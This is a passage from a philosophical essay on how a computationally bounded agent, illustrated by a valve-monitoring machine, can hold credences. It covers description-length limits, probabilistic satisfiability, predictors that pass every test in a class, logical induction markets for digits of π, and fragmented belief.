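Description length may not be enough to fix the credences as well. Attributing to the machine the shortest model that fits everything it does would turn Lewis's preference for natural rules into a matter of counting bits, but a bent rule can be only slightly longer than a natural one. The rule that switches to 0.5 after a million valves needs only one extra clause, and the number in it takes only 20 bits. In the discussion below his essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Steinhardt makes a similar point about programs that represent possible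 worlds. For each program, another of nearly the same length behaves identically until the agent's next decision and then attaches an enormous penalty to that decision. A change of language can shift the relative lengths by much more than a few dozen bits, so the bent rule may be the shorter one in another language.

### Missing combinations

A machine may have beliefs about two events but none about the event that both happen. Suppose *k* is 60 and the machine can describe, for any ten valves, the event that all ten fail. There are 5.4 × 10^20 groups of twenty valves but only 2.3 × 10^18 strings of at most 60 bits, so in any language, more than 99 per cent of these groups have no description for the event that all twenty valves fail. Yet the machine can describe the failure of ten of those valves and the failure of the other ten.

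The machine can't just add the missing combinations. Every event about the valves is a combination of statements about single valves, so a list that contains those statements and is closed under "and", "or" and "not" contains all 2^(2^100) events.

The gaps cause the most trouble when the machine learns. To update its credence in *P* on evidence *E* by conditionalization, the machine needs a credence in "*P* and *E*". If the description of that event is too long, the machine can't apply the rule. For example, suppose each morning's sensor report takes 1,000 bits. A machine with a limit of 1,400 bits could learn from one report, but the conjunction of two may need 2,000 bits.

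De Finetti's theory can handle an incomplete list of events. Credences in any set of events are coherent if at least one probability function over all the events agrees with them, though they may determine only a range of probabilities for an event outside the set. The difficulty is in checking whether the credences are coherent. Suppose that, for each pair of valves among valves 1, 2 and 3, the machine has a credence of 0.7 that exactly one valve in the pair fails. Any two of these credences are compatible, but the three together are incoherent. Each valve either works or fails, so at most two of the three pairs can contain exactly one failure. If the machine pays 70 cents per pair for a ticket that returns $1 if exactly one valve in the pair fails, it spends $2.10 and gets back at most $2.

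The general problem of deciding whether any probability function agrees with a given list of credences is called probabilistic satisfiability. It is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, because a formula has a solution exactly when a credence of 1 in it is coherent. In 1988, George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is NP-complete. This remains true even if each credence concerns at most two valves, so keeping the descriptions short doesn't help. A machine that computes all its credences exactly from one model doesn't need to check them, because they are automatically coherent, but credences that it estimates or takes from several models may be incoherent.

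### Short descriptions that take too long

A short description can be impractical to apply. The states of the 100 valves can be read as a 100-bit computer program, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a working valve. The event that this program eventually stops is a definite set of outcomes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. The machine might inspect every valve and still be unable to tell whether the event had happened.

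We could therefore limit the running time too, and count only descriptions that decide within *t* steps whether any given outcome belongs to the event. In 1973, Leonid Levin proposed combining the two limits by adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps scores about 120. A limit on either running time or this combined score would exclude the program example unless the same set of outcomes had a faster description. The pipe example would still count, because checking whether water reaches the town is quick.

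A time limit lets a machine that can sample from its model give a rough answer about any event on the list by simulation. Unlikely evidence and very rare events are still a problem, for the same reasons as before.

Limiting the machine's hypotheses in the same way is riskier. Steinhardt doubts that it makes sense to speak of computable approximations to AIXI. At the least, an agent that ignores every hypothesis above some length needs a reason to think its predictions resemble those of a less limited agent. A theorem from complexity theory provides such a reason, for a suitable meaning of "resemble".

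### A simple predictor that passes every test

Suppose the valve machine gets a report *x* from its sensors each morning and has to predict whether the plant will stop that day. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability of a stop given the report, according to some enormously complicated rule. The rule might be a perfect physical model of the plant, or a table with a separate number for every possible report. Let *h*(*x*) be the machine's own prediction. A test is a function *f* that gives every report a weight between −1 and 1. For example, one test might give humid mornings a weight of 1 and all other mornings a weight of 0. The machine's average error on a test is

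E[*f*(*x*) × (*g*(*x*) − *h*(*x*))],

where E stands for the average over reports, with common reports counting for more. The machine passes the test if its average error lies between −ε and ε.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that for any rule *g* and any class of tests, one can construct a predictor that passes every test in the class and is a simple combination of a few of those tests.

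1. Start with *h*(*x*) = ½ for every report.
2. Look for a test in the class on which the average error is above ε or below −ε. If there is none, stop.
3. If the error is above ε, add ε × *f*(*x*) to *h*(*x*) for every report, and if it is below −ε, subtract the same amount. Change any prediction above 1 to 1 and any prediction below 0 to 0. Then go back to step 2.

Suppose half of all mornings are humid, *g* averages 0.8 on those mornings, and ε is 0.05. At first the machine predicts 0.5, so its average error on the humidity test is ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. It raises its prediction for humid mornings in steps of 0.05 until it reaches 0.70. The average error is now ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, and the machine passes this test.

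To see why the process must end, consider the average squared gap between *g* and *h*. It starts at ¼ or less, because no probability is more than ½ away from ½. When the machine adds ε × *f*(*x*), the squared gap for each report becomes

(*g* − *h* − ε*f*)² = (*g* − *h*)² − 2ε*f*(*g* − *h*) + ε²*f*².

The average of *f*(*g* − *h*) is above ε, since the machine failed the test, so the middle term lowers the average by more than 2ε². The last term raises it by at most ε². Each round therefore lowers the average squared gap by more than ε². (Subtracting works the same way, and moving a prediction back to 0 or 1 can only bring it closer to *g*.) The average squared gap can't fall below zero, so the process stops within 1/(4ε²) rounds, which is 100 rounds when ε = 0.05.

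Trevisan and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1 and start at 0, which gives a bound of 1/ε² in their units. They also prove a version of the theorem by treating it as a game in which one player chooses predictors and the other chooses tests. Either some mixture of simple predictors passes every test, or there is a mixture of tests that every simple predictor fails, and they show that the second is impossible.

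The number of rounds doesn't depend on the complexity of *g*, the number of possible reports or the number of tests. If each test has a description of at most 1,400 bits, the machine can store the predictor in under 18 kilobytes, as a list of at most 100 tests, each with a plus or minus sign. The predictor passes all of the tests, and there may be as many as 5.5 × 10^421 of them.

This is the best mathematical support for the proposal. Suppose a test gives weight 1 to the reports in some set *S* and 0 to the rest. The average of *f*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) is then the machine's credence that the report is in *S* and the plant stops. If the machine passes the test, this credence is within ε of the credence that *g* implies. So for every set of reports with a short description, a small machine can have nearly the same credence as an unlimited agent that uses the complicated rule.

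### What the tests miss

Passing every test in the class doesn't determine the machine's credence about any particular morning. Suppose *g* is always 0 or 1, each for half of the reports, and no test in the class can tell the two halves apart. A machine that predicts ½ for every report passes before it has made any corrections, though each prediction is off by ½. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) discuss a case like this in *Outcome Indistinguishability* and conclude that ½ captures the best understanding that limited computation allows. But *g* also passes every test. The averages of two passing predictors can differ by at most 2ε on any test, but these two predictors differ by ½ on every report.

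The guarantee is also weak for rare conditions. If one morning in five is cold, an average error of 0.05 over all mornings allows an average error of 0.25 on the cold ones. If floods happen once in a million days, the machine can predict anything for those days and still meet the guarantee.

Predicting the whole plant is harder than predicting one yes-or-no outcome. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) strengthens the theorem for outcomes of several bits. Its predictor sorts the cases into at most (1/ε)^(2^*l*) groups for an outcome of *l* bits. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 100 groups for one valve and 10^32 for five.

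Trevisan and colleagues also show how to imitate a distribution over all 2^100 outcomes with one that a machine can sample from. The size of the required program may grow with the ratio between the probability of the likeliest outcome and 2^−100, the probability it would have if all outcomes were equally likely. When each valve independently fails with probability 0.01, the likeliest outcome is that they all work, which has probability 0.37. The ratio is then nearly 5 × 10^29, so the guarantee is useless for reliable valves.

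The machine could use the independent model as its baseline instead of equal probabilities, since the theorem allows any baseline. This helps only if the complicated distribution is close to the independent one. In the model with cold weather, the probability that a particular ten valves fail and the rest work is about 1,900 times as high as in the independent model.

The predictor also generally has to be larger than the tests. Trevisan and colleagues prove that for any given size there is a rule *g* for which every predictor of that size fails some test only moderately larger than the predictor. They choose a rule slightly too complicated for any predictor of that size to imitate, and the test that the predictors fail computes this rule. So an observer with somewhat more computing power than the machine may be able to show that the machine's credences are biased.

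Dwork and Tankala's *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) gets around this by fixing the rule first and choosing the size afterwards. For any rule, there is some size at which a predictor passes even tests that are polynomially larger than itself. To see why, consider a predictor that grows in jumps, each time to the hundredth power of its previous size. Only a limited number of jumps can reduce the squared gap by much, so at some point the next jump hardly helps, and no test of about that size can expose the predictor. But the predictor may need to be extremely large. For tests up to the hundredth power of its size and an error of 0.1, their *Supersimulators* (2025) gives an upper limit of *n*^(10^300) on the predictor's size, where *n* is the number of bits in a report. There is also no guarantee that a given machine's size is one that works.

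### Questioning the predictor

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that examines a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes attached or outcomes generated at random from the program's predictions. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test in a chosen class can do more than slightly better than chance at telling the real outcomes from the generated ones.

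The board may have one of four kinds of access. It may see only the files and outcomes, or it may also see the program's prediction for each patient in the sample. It may be able to request predictions for any patient, or even read the program's code. With either of the first two kinds of access, there is always a program that passes and is only about 1/ε² times as large as the tests.

This changes once the board can ask questions. Assuming that a well-studied counting problem about networks is as hard as it seems, Dwork and colleagues prove that for some patterns of outcomes, a program must be far larger than the tests it has to pass. Their proof uses a series of problems, each harder than the last but easy for anyone who can get answers to the one before. The program has to predict the answers to all of them. The board checks the program's answers to the easiest problem directly, uses those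 answers to check the next problem, and continues up the series. Because the board can rely on answers it has already checked, its tests can be much smaller than the program, which has to solve the hard problems unaided.

If someone has a belief about whether the plant will stop today, we expect their answers about similar mornings to be consistent with it. But a small predictor may pass every short test of its record and still fail a check that uses its own answers.

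### Finding the test that fails

The construction requires the machine to find a test that it fails, and this may be much harder than storing the resulting predictor. Trying all 5.5 × 10^421 tests one by one, the basic method that Dwork and colleagues describe, would take more than 10^400 years at a billion tests a second. Data is a lesser obstacle. By Hoeffding's inequality, records of about 780,000 mornings are enough to estimate a fixed predictor's average error on all the tests at once, to within 0.05 and with 95 per cent confidence.

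For some classes of tests, the search is easy. If there is one test for each pair of valves, the machine can try all 4,950. But a fast search over short programs in general would break ciphers. Suppose that whether the plant stops depends on the morning's report after it has been encrypted with a secret 128-bit key. A short test containing the key would expose the machine's errors at once, but the machine would have to break the cipher to find that test. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) accordingly treats the difficulty of learning a predictor from examples separately from the predictor's complexity.

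### Beliefs an agent has and beliefs it ought to have

These theorems are about circuits, graphs and risk scores. They apply to belief only if we interpret a predictor's outputs as credences, which the mathematics doesn't require. Even then, the theorems show only that a good predictor would fit in the machine's memory. The machine that always answers 0.5 has room for such a predictor but doesn't contain one. It would be wrong to attribute the good predictor's credences to this machine, because they don't affect anything it does.

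The proposal therefore works better as an account of the beliefs a machine ought to have. A machine of a given size ought to have credences that no short test shows to be biased. A machine can meet this standard without being logically omniscient or right about every case. The standard also fits Neyman's (2024) *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, which argues that reaching a reasonably accurate belief is still crucial when limits on computation or information rule out a perfectly accurate one.

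But a machine can hardly be faulted for missing a test it had no feasible way to find. A fairer standard would cover only the tests the machine could discover with the time and data it has. By that standard, the machine that always answers 0.5 should have a higher credence that the plant will stop on humid mornings, because a quick look at its records would reveal the error. The standard would not require it to find the key to the cipher.

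## Can an agent have a credence in what logic already settles?

In 1967, Leonard Savage described a difficulty for his own theory. To comply fully with it, someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the digit of π in decimal place 10^100 is a 7. The known methods for computing the nth decimal digit take at least n steps, so a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need more than 10^83 years to compute this one. Most people would value the ticket at about ten cents, because there are ten possible digits, nothing seems to favour any of them, and the first million decimal places of π contain 99,800 sevens.

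The laws of probability don't allow the ten-cent price. The definition of π settles the digit, so it is the same in every outcome. "The digit is a 7" must therefore have probability 1, like "1 + 1 = 2", if it is true, and probability 0 if it is false. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. De Finetti's argument about sure losses also counts against the price, since an opponent who knows the digit can buy or sell the ticket at a guaranteed profit.

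This is the hardest case for the idea that an agent believes what its model implies. In the pipe example, the machine's stored probabilities imply a particular number, and its simulations come close to it. For the digit of π, every coherent model implies the same number. If that number were the person's credence, everyone would already be certain of the right digit. Ten cents doesn't approximate that number either. If the digit is a 7, 50 cents is closer than ten cents to the implied value of a dollar, but it is a bad price, because someone who paid it for tickets on a thousand distant digits would probably lose about $400.

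Anyone who thinks the person really has a credence of one in ten must also say what it is a credence in. If the digit is a 7, "the digit is a 7" and "1 + 1 = 2" describe the same event, the set of all outcomes. Most of the proposals therefore attach credences to sentences, since different sentences can describe the same event.

### Coherence relative to what one has worked out

Ian Hacking's proposal, also from 1967, replaces logical possibility with possibility for a particular person. Roughly, something is possible for you if you do not know that it is false. Logic may rule out a 7 in place 10^100, but a 7 remains possible for you until you find this out, so you may give it a credence above 0. If you know that the digit is exactly one of ten, your ten credences should add up to 1, and you could give each digit one-tenth. Hacking didn't assume that people combine the things they know, so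 you may know *P*, and know that if *P* then *Q*, yet not know *Q*.

But this excuses too much. The machine described earlier answers 0.10 for "at least one of valves 1 to 10 fails" and 0.15 for "not all of valves 1 to 10 work". If it hasn't noticed that these describe the same event, it breaks none of Hacking's rules. Hacking hoped to impose some constraint through bets against an opponent who knows no more than the agent does. But as Ellery Eells pointed out in 1985, if the agent is unaware of an incoherence, so is such an opponent. Skipper and Bjerring take up this criticism in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* and conclude that nothing in Hacking's theory reflects ordinary people's ability to reason logically.

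A chess position determines the result of perfect play, but a player's confidence about that result can reasonably rise and fall as they examine more moves, even though they learn nothing new about the position on the board. In 1977 Good called such estimates dynamic probabilities. On this view, an agent has a credence at a particular stage of thought, so you can have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 before you calculate it and 0 afterwards, without getting new evidence or having made a mistake.

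Dynamic probabilities, which change as an agent thinks, cannot obey the standard laws of probability, because satisfying those laws takes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this point and observes that later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality still use ordinary probability for the results of unfinished computations. But if the standard laws do not govern an agent that is still thinking, something else must explain why 0.1 is a better credence than 0.9. The fact that credences change with thought does not explain this.

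### A few sentences at a time

Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that an agent with limited deductive ability should assign probabilities over a limited set of sentences and respect the logical connections it can establish among them. For example, the set might contain the ten sentences "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9" and the information that exactly one of them is true. A credence of one-tenth in each is coherent within this set. These credences conflict with arithmetic only if the agent adds enough of the calculation to the set to derive the digit.

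This suits a finite mind, which needs no credence in anything outside the set. It also means that what an agent believes depends on which sentences the set contains. Gaifman accepted this and stressed that subjective probabilities change with context.

Daniel Garber had suggested something similar in 1983. He gave each problem its own language and added sentences such as "*A* entails *B*", which the agent treats as simple and can be unsure about. A physicist can then become more confident in a theory by discovering that it entails some well-known observation. But Garber's languages allow any combination of their sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and the agent must be certain of every combination that is true by its form alone. No agent we know of could recognise all of these in a language with even 100 simple sentences. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss logical truths mainly because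 they have limited resources for reasoning in whatever language they use, not because their vocabulary is small.

### One easy step at a time

It seems natural to require an agent to get the obvious logical relations right and excuse it for missing the rest. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this fails for an agent with a single credence in every sentence. Suppose that *A*₁ obviously entails *A*₂, which obviously entails *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ. An agent respects an entailment if it is at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. If it respects every step, then

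Cr(*A*₁) ≤ Cr(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ Cr(*A*ₙ).

If your credences respect each obvious step in a chain of entailments from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, they also respect the entailment from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, which may be far from obvious. A calculation of a digit of π is such a chain, so if you are certain of the starting point and every step is obvious, you must be certain of the result.

The violation can be very small at each step. Suppose the chain has 9,000 steps, and an agent's credence falls evenly from 1 at the start to 0.1 at the end. It drops by only 0.0001 per step, so the agent is badly wrong about the whole chain even though it nearly respects each step.

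The argument also assumes that the agent has a credence in every sentence along the way. If a finite agent has credences only in *A*₁ and *A*ₙ, it can be certain of the first and doubtful of the second without violating any obvious entailment. Gaps in its credences can therefore keep it from having to be logically omniscient, but only until it works through the chain. As it does so, it forms the missing credences one at a time, and at each step it should carry its confidence forward.

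Skipper and Bjerring's own proposal describes what an agent can infer with limited cognitive resources, instead of imposing logical constraints on its credences at a single moment. Roughly, an agent that is certain of *A*₁ and has the resources for three steps can become certain of *A*₄, but it need not be certain of *A*₄ yet, and it may be unable to reach *A*₁₀₀₀. This makes the agent logically competent without making it omniscient. The proposal also fits Audi's distinction, because an agent that could easily infer something but has not yet done so is only disposed to believe it.

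Paolo Baldi and Hykel Hosni instead build the limit on an agent's reasoning into its degrees of belief. Their depth-bounded probability measures depth by nested suppositions, much like the levels of belief for a limited reasoner. In a simple version, the agent gives weights to pieces of information, and its degree of belief in a sentence at depth *k* is the total weight of the information from which it can derive the sentence with at most *k* nested suppositions. Suppose the valve machine gives a weight of 0.6 to a report that valve 2 or valve 3 has failed and that either failure makes the pressure low, and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted. At depth 0, its degree of belief that the pressure is low is 0 because, as before, deriving this takes one supposition. At depth 1, it is 0.6. Its degree of belief that the pressure is not low is 0 at both depths.

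The two degrees of belief need not add up to 1, and the shortfall shows how much the agent has left unsettled. Under suitable conditions, these measures approach ordinary probabilities as the depth increases, and with some restrictions an agent can compute them in polynomial time at any fixed depth. But if an agent puts all its weight on the definition of π, then at any depth it can manage, it has a degree of belief of 0 that the digit is a 7 and 0 that it isn't. This describes its ignorance accurately but gives it no reason to pay ten cents for the ticket. To reach a degree of belief of one in ten, it must use something other than deduction, such as the frequency of sevens among the digits it knows.

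### A market in sentences

According to *New report*, a 2014 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Paul Christiano suggested a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and updating them on observations. The main difficulty was relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner to meet it, while still allowing useful inferences. Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what we observe, so physical observations, such as a calculator's display, can be evidence about mathematics.

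Hacking and Christiano relax a law of probability until someone proves the relevant implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this alone doesn't tell us what the probabilities should be before the proof. They propose logical induction, which treats credences as prices in a market.

Suppose a reasoner posts a list of prices for mathematical sentences each morning. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. In one version, each day's list is finite, and any sentence not on it has a price of 0. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems. For example, by day *n* it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with a proof of at most *n* characters.

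A trader is a program that takes the day's number and all prices up to and including today's, and outputs how many shares to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy in time polynomial in the day's number. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

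Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15. After that, every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If logic guarantees that at least one of two sentences is true, and they cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares in each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

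Hacking's opponent could exploit only what the agent already knew. In this market the opponents include every efficient trading program, so a reasoner that fails to notice a simple incoherence will eventually lose money to one of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. It works as follows.

1. List all the efficient traders, by pairing every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit.
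2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any order that might lose more than the budget allows.
3. Combine the traders into one large trading firm. Traders later in the list count for less, and the firm includes only the first *n* of them on day *n*. If any single trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
4. Search for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing today, with a limit that halves every day. The firm's total gain then never exceeds a fixed amount, so it cannot exploit the market.

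The last step works because the traders must respond to prices continuously. If the firm buys a sentence at 40 cents and sells it at 60, it does neither at some price in between. Without this rule, no price would stop the trading in the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at any other price, because it would then be false.

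Because nobody can exploit the prices, the price of each sentence settles to a limit. If a price kept falling below 30 cents and rising above 40, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limits are coherent, again because the prices can't be exploited. Every theorem has a limit of 1, every sentence that the axioms refute has a limit of 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the limit for "one or the other" is the sum of their limits.

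The reasoner can also give a sentence a high price before it has a proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. We can prove this for any particular input by running the program. That may take an enormous time, but the sentence "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down. Once *n* is large enough, the reasoner prices the *n*th such sentence near a dollar by day *n*, perhaps long before the program finishes.

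Another theorem is about the digits of π. Suppose the *n*th sentence says that a certain digit is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so fast that the reasoner cannot compute the *n*th one by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions with the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any fixed tower of powers. Assume that no efficient method, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these sentences in which the frequency of sevens differs from one in ten. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches ten cents. If the price kept dropping below nine cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the theorem prover to settle the sentence, and make a profit on average.

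This is the best justification available for assigning the digit a probability of one in ten. Although the digit isn't random, the agent has no feasible way to do better, and it would lose money in the long run at any other price. The argument is similar to the one for the simple predictor that passes every short test, but with traders instead of tests.

However, the theorem concerns infinite sequences of sentences and does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the sequence of prices is a logical inductor. A reasoner could therefore price "the digit in place 10^100 is a 7" at 99 cents for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor.

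The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Its running time depends on the order in which it tries traders and prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for it but call it "abysmal". With 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are more than 10^200 possible price lists, and checking one by brute force may mean considering up to 2^100 ways for the sentences to be true or false.

No program can also calculate in general how long to wait for an accurate price. Suppose one could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. We could then decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence. We would search for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the days calculated for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually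 find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar, so we eventually find the price outside one of the margins after the calculated day.

### Today's price or the limit?

A logical inductor has two numbers for each sentence, today's price and the limit that the price approaches. In slides for a talk on the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues show three credences, each after a minute's thought, after a day's thought and in the limit. The credence that a ten-sided die shows a 7 stays at 10 per cent throughout. Given a snapshot, the credence goes from 10 to 15 to 16 per cent as the reasoner works out what the snapshot implies. The credence that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 goes from 10 to 1 to 0 per cent.

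The limit is a sensible candidate for what the reasoner's evidence supports about the snapshot. But for the digit of √10, as for every sentence the axioms prove or refute, the limit is the truth. If the limit were the reasoner's belief, the reasoner would already be certain of every distant digit of π, and Savage's problem would return. The limit also doesn't explain why the reasoner would pay ten cents for the ticket today.

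*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats today's price for a claim as part of the reasoner's state of belief, which explains how the reasoner can have a credence in something logic already settles. In the theory's original account, the reasoner writes out its beliefs as if in a spreadsheet, with a new column each day. The account gives the example of a long sum of ones, where you have to stop and count before you can say whether the total is even. Writing everything down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. On this theory, then, a finite mind believes only what it stores.

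This account has the same problem as the others with anything the agent hasn't stored. If neither a sentence nor its negation is on today's list, both have a price of 0. These zeros are only placeholders and don't mean that the reasoner is certain both are false. It is more natural to say that the reasoner has no credence in either sentence yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Logic doesn't determine the exact number, so two logical inductors with the same axioms may approach different numbers. The limit can depend on details of the program, such as the order in which it lists the traders. Because this limit depends partly on the particular reasoner, it has a better claim to be that reasoner's belief than a limit fixed by logic, if what further computation would approach can count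 as a belief at all.

### Choosing without pricing every sentence

A market in sentences doesn't by itself determine what the reasoner should do, or which sentences are worth thinking about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start with decisions instead. Each hypothesis in their theory consists of a recommended option and a predicted reward. Roughly, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted.

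Suppose a machine must repeatedly choose between 15 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a certain digit of π is a 7. The digits are too far along for the machine to compute beforehand, but someone computes each one later and pays out the winning tickets. One hypothesis is that the machine should always take the ticket and can expect 50 cents from it. When the machine tests this, the tickets bring in about ten cents each on average, so it stops relying on that hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that the machine should take the 15 cents, and its estimate of the payoff proves accurate. The machine ends up taking the 15 cents nearly every time.

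This machine does not need to store a credence that any particular digit is a 7. An interpreter who varied the sure payment might still find that the machine learns to switch to the ticket when the payment falls below about ten cents, and de Finetti would then say that its credence is 0.1. A number that one agent stores in memory can therefore exist in another only as a pattern in its choices. Oesterheld and colleagues also designed the theory for agents whose environments include predictions of their actions, as in games against other players. They argue that assuming logical omniscience in such cases can lead to contradictions.

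### Information for one purpose but not another

In the 1980s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a rival account that keeps ordinary probability but drops the assumption that an agent has a single set of credences. Lewis gave the example of his own past beliefs that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, but he didn't infer everything from the contradiction, because different fragments of his beliefs guided him on different occasions.

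Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of decision. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has left the solution on a note within easy reach. It is obviously rational for Watson to look at the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the solution. Looking would then take a little effort and gain him nothing, so the theory implies that he should not look.

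Elga and Rayo begin with a crossword example to explain how someone can have information without being able to use it. Two people both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Asked for a six-letter word that ends in MT, one writes it in at once and the other is stuck. The second person could still use the word in an essay, or say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. Elga and Rayo conclude that we should ask what information a person can access for which purpose, rather than what information the person has regardless of purpose.

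They represent the agent with an access table. Each row describes a condition in which the agent might have to choose, such as "working on the puzzle, with the word *dreamt* in mind", and gives a coherent probability function for that condition. The agent should maximise expected utility using the row that applies. As attention shifts, new obvious logical information becomes available. The agent can also weigh the costs and benefits of attending to something next, so the theory can assign a value to a train of thought, which Savage's could not.

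The table accounts well for some cases where a single credence seemed impossible. If the valve machine's scheduler and alarm use different failure probabilities for valve 12, the machine has one credence for scheduling and another for raising the alarm, and there is no further fact about what it believes overall. The same is true of a machine that uses one model for repairs and another for ordering parts.

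The digit of π is harder to model because Elga and Rayo's probability functions are coherent and apply to sets of possible worlds, so every row must give the fact about the digit a probability of 0 or 1. Stalnaker suggested that someone who is ignorant of a mathematical truth is really ignorant of what a sentence expresses. On this view, you can have a credence of one in ten that the words "the digit in place 10^100 is a 7" express a truth. Hartry Field objected that what each word means and how sentences get their meanings from words already settle whether the sentence is true. A coherent agent who knew these facts would again be certain of the answer.

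Defenders can reply that you know these facts in separate fragments and have never brought them together. That is plausible for "dreamt", which the second puzzle-solver has stored and could use in an essay. It is much less plausible for a digit that takes 10^100 steps to compute, because you may have no access to the answer for any purpose. Fragmentation explains how an agent can fail to use information it has, but the person who bets on π doesn't seem to have the information.

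Critics such as Aaron Norby and Daniel Hoek worry that an access table could become a mere list of dispositions. If "working on the puzzle with *dreamt* in mind" has its own row, then so might every other question in every other situation, and the table would describe the agent's behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo answer that a good table's conditions should be fine enough to capture most of the agent's rational dispositions, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. They also allow that different tables may suit different theoretical contexts, and they don't claim that the rows correspond to separate parts of the mind.

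For the valve machine, two rows are enough to explain why the scheduler and the alarm behave differently, and we can find both sets of numbers in its memory.

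## If an agent can only approximate its model, can anyone find out what it believes?

We can find a machine's numbers in its memory and still not know what it believes about a particular event, because someone has to work out what the numbers imply. For the mesh of pipes, the valve machine's model consists of a plan and 100 failure probabilities. Together with the machine's evidence, the model implies an exact probability that water reaches the town. The machine can't compute that probability, so it uses an approximate procedure. It simulates many days, counts how often water arrives, and produces an answer such as 0.61.

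Suppose the machine's underlying belief is the probability its model implies, and its error is its answer minus that belief. If the machine could compute the error, it could subtract it from the answer and get the belief exactly. So computing the error is as hard as exact inference, which the machine can't do. Neither the machine nor anyone else with the same limits can therefore find out exactly what the machine believes.

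This hardly matters for the pipes, because simulation usually gets within 0.01 of the underlying belief, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But other procedures can produce an answer with no way to tell how far it is from the underlying belief.

### Two valves that always agree

Suppose a model gives probability ½ to both of two valves failing and ½ to both working. Valve 1 then fails with probability ½. Nobody needs an approximation for two valves, but a machine with a hundred interacting valves may use the mean-field approximation. This treats the valves as independent and looks for the failure probabilities that fit the model best. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation *q* to the model *p*:

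D = sum of *q*(*w*) × log(*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*)) over all outcomes *w* with *q*(*w*) above 0.

It is 0 if the two agree perfectly, and larger for a worse fit.

Let *a* and *b* be the approximation's failure probabilities for valves 1 and 2. The approximation gives probability *a* × (1 − *b*) to valve 1 alone failing and (1 − *a*) × *b* to valve 2 alone failing. The model gives each of these outcomes probability 0, so the divergence is infinite unless both products are 0. That requires *a* = *b* = 1 or *a* = *b* = 0, so the machine ends up certain either that both valves fail or that both work. In either case the divergence is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2), and the answer about valve 1 is off by ½.

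Measuring the divergence from the model to the approximation instead would give the right answer, ½ for each valve. But this requires computing averages over the model's probabilities, and the machine uses an approximation to avoid that computation.

Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, analysed a version of this example, taken from physics, in which the two variables usually agree but don't have to. In terms of the valves, the model always implies ½ for each. The approximation also gives ½ if the valves agree with probability up to about 0.88. If they agree with probability 0.92, it gives either 0.83 for both or 0.17 for both.

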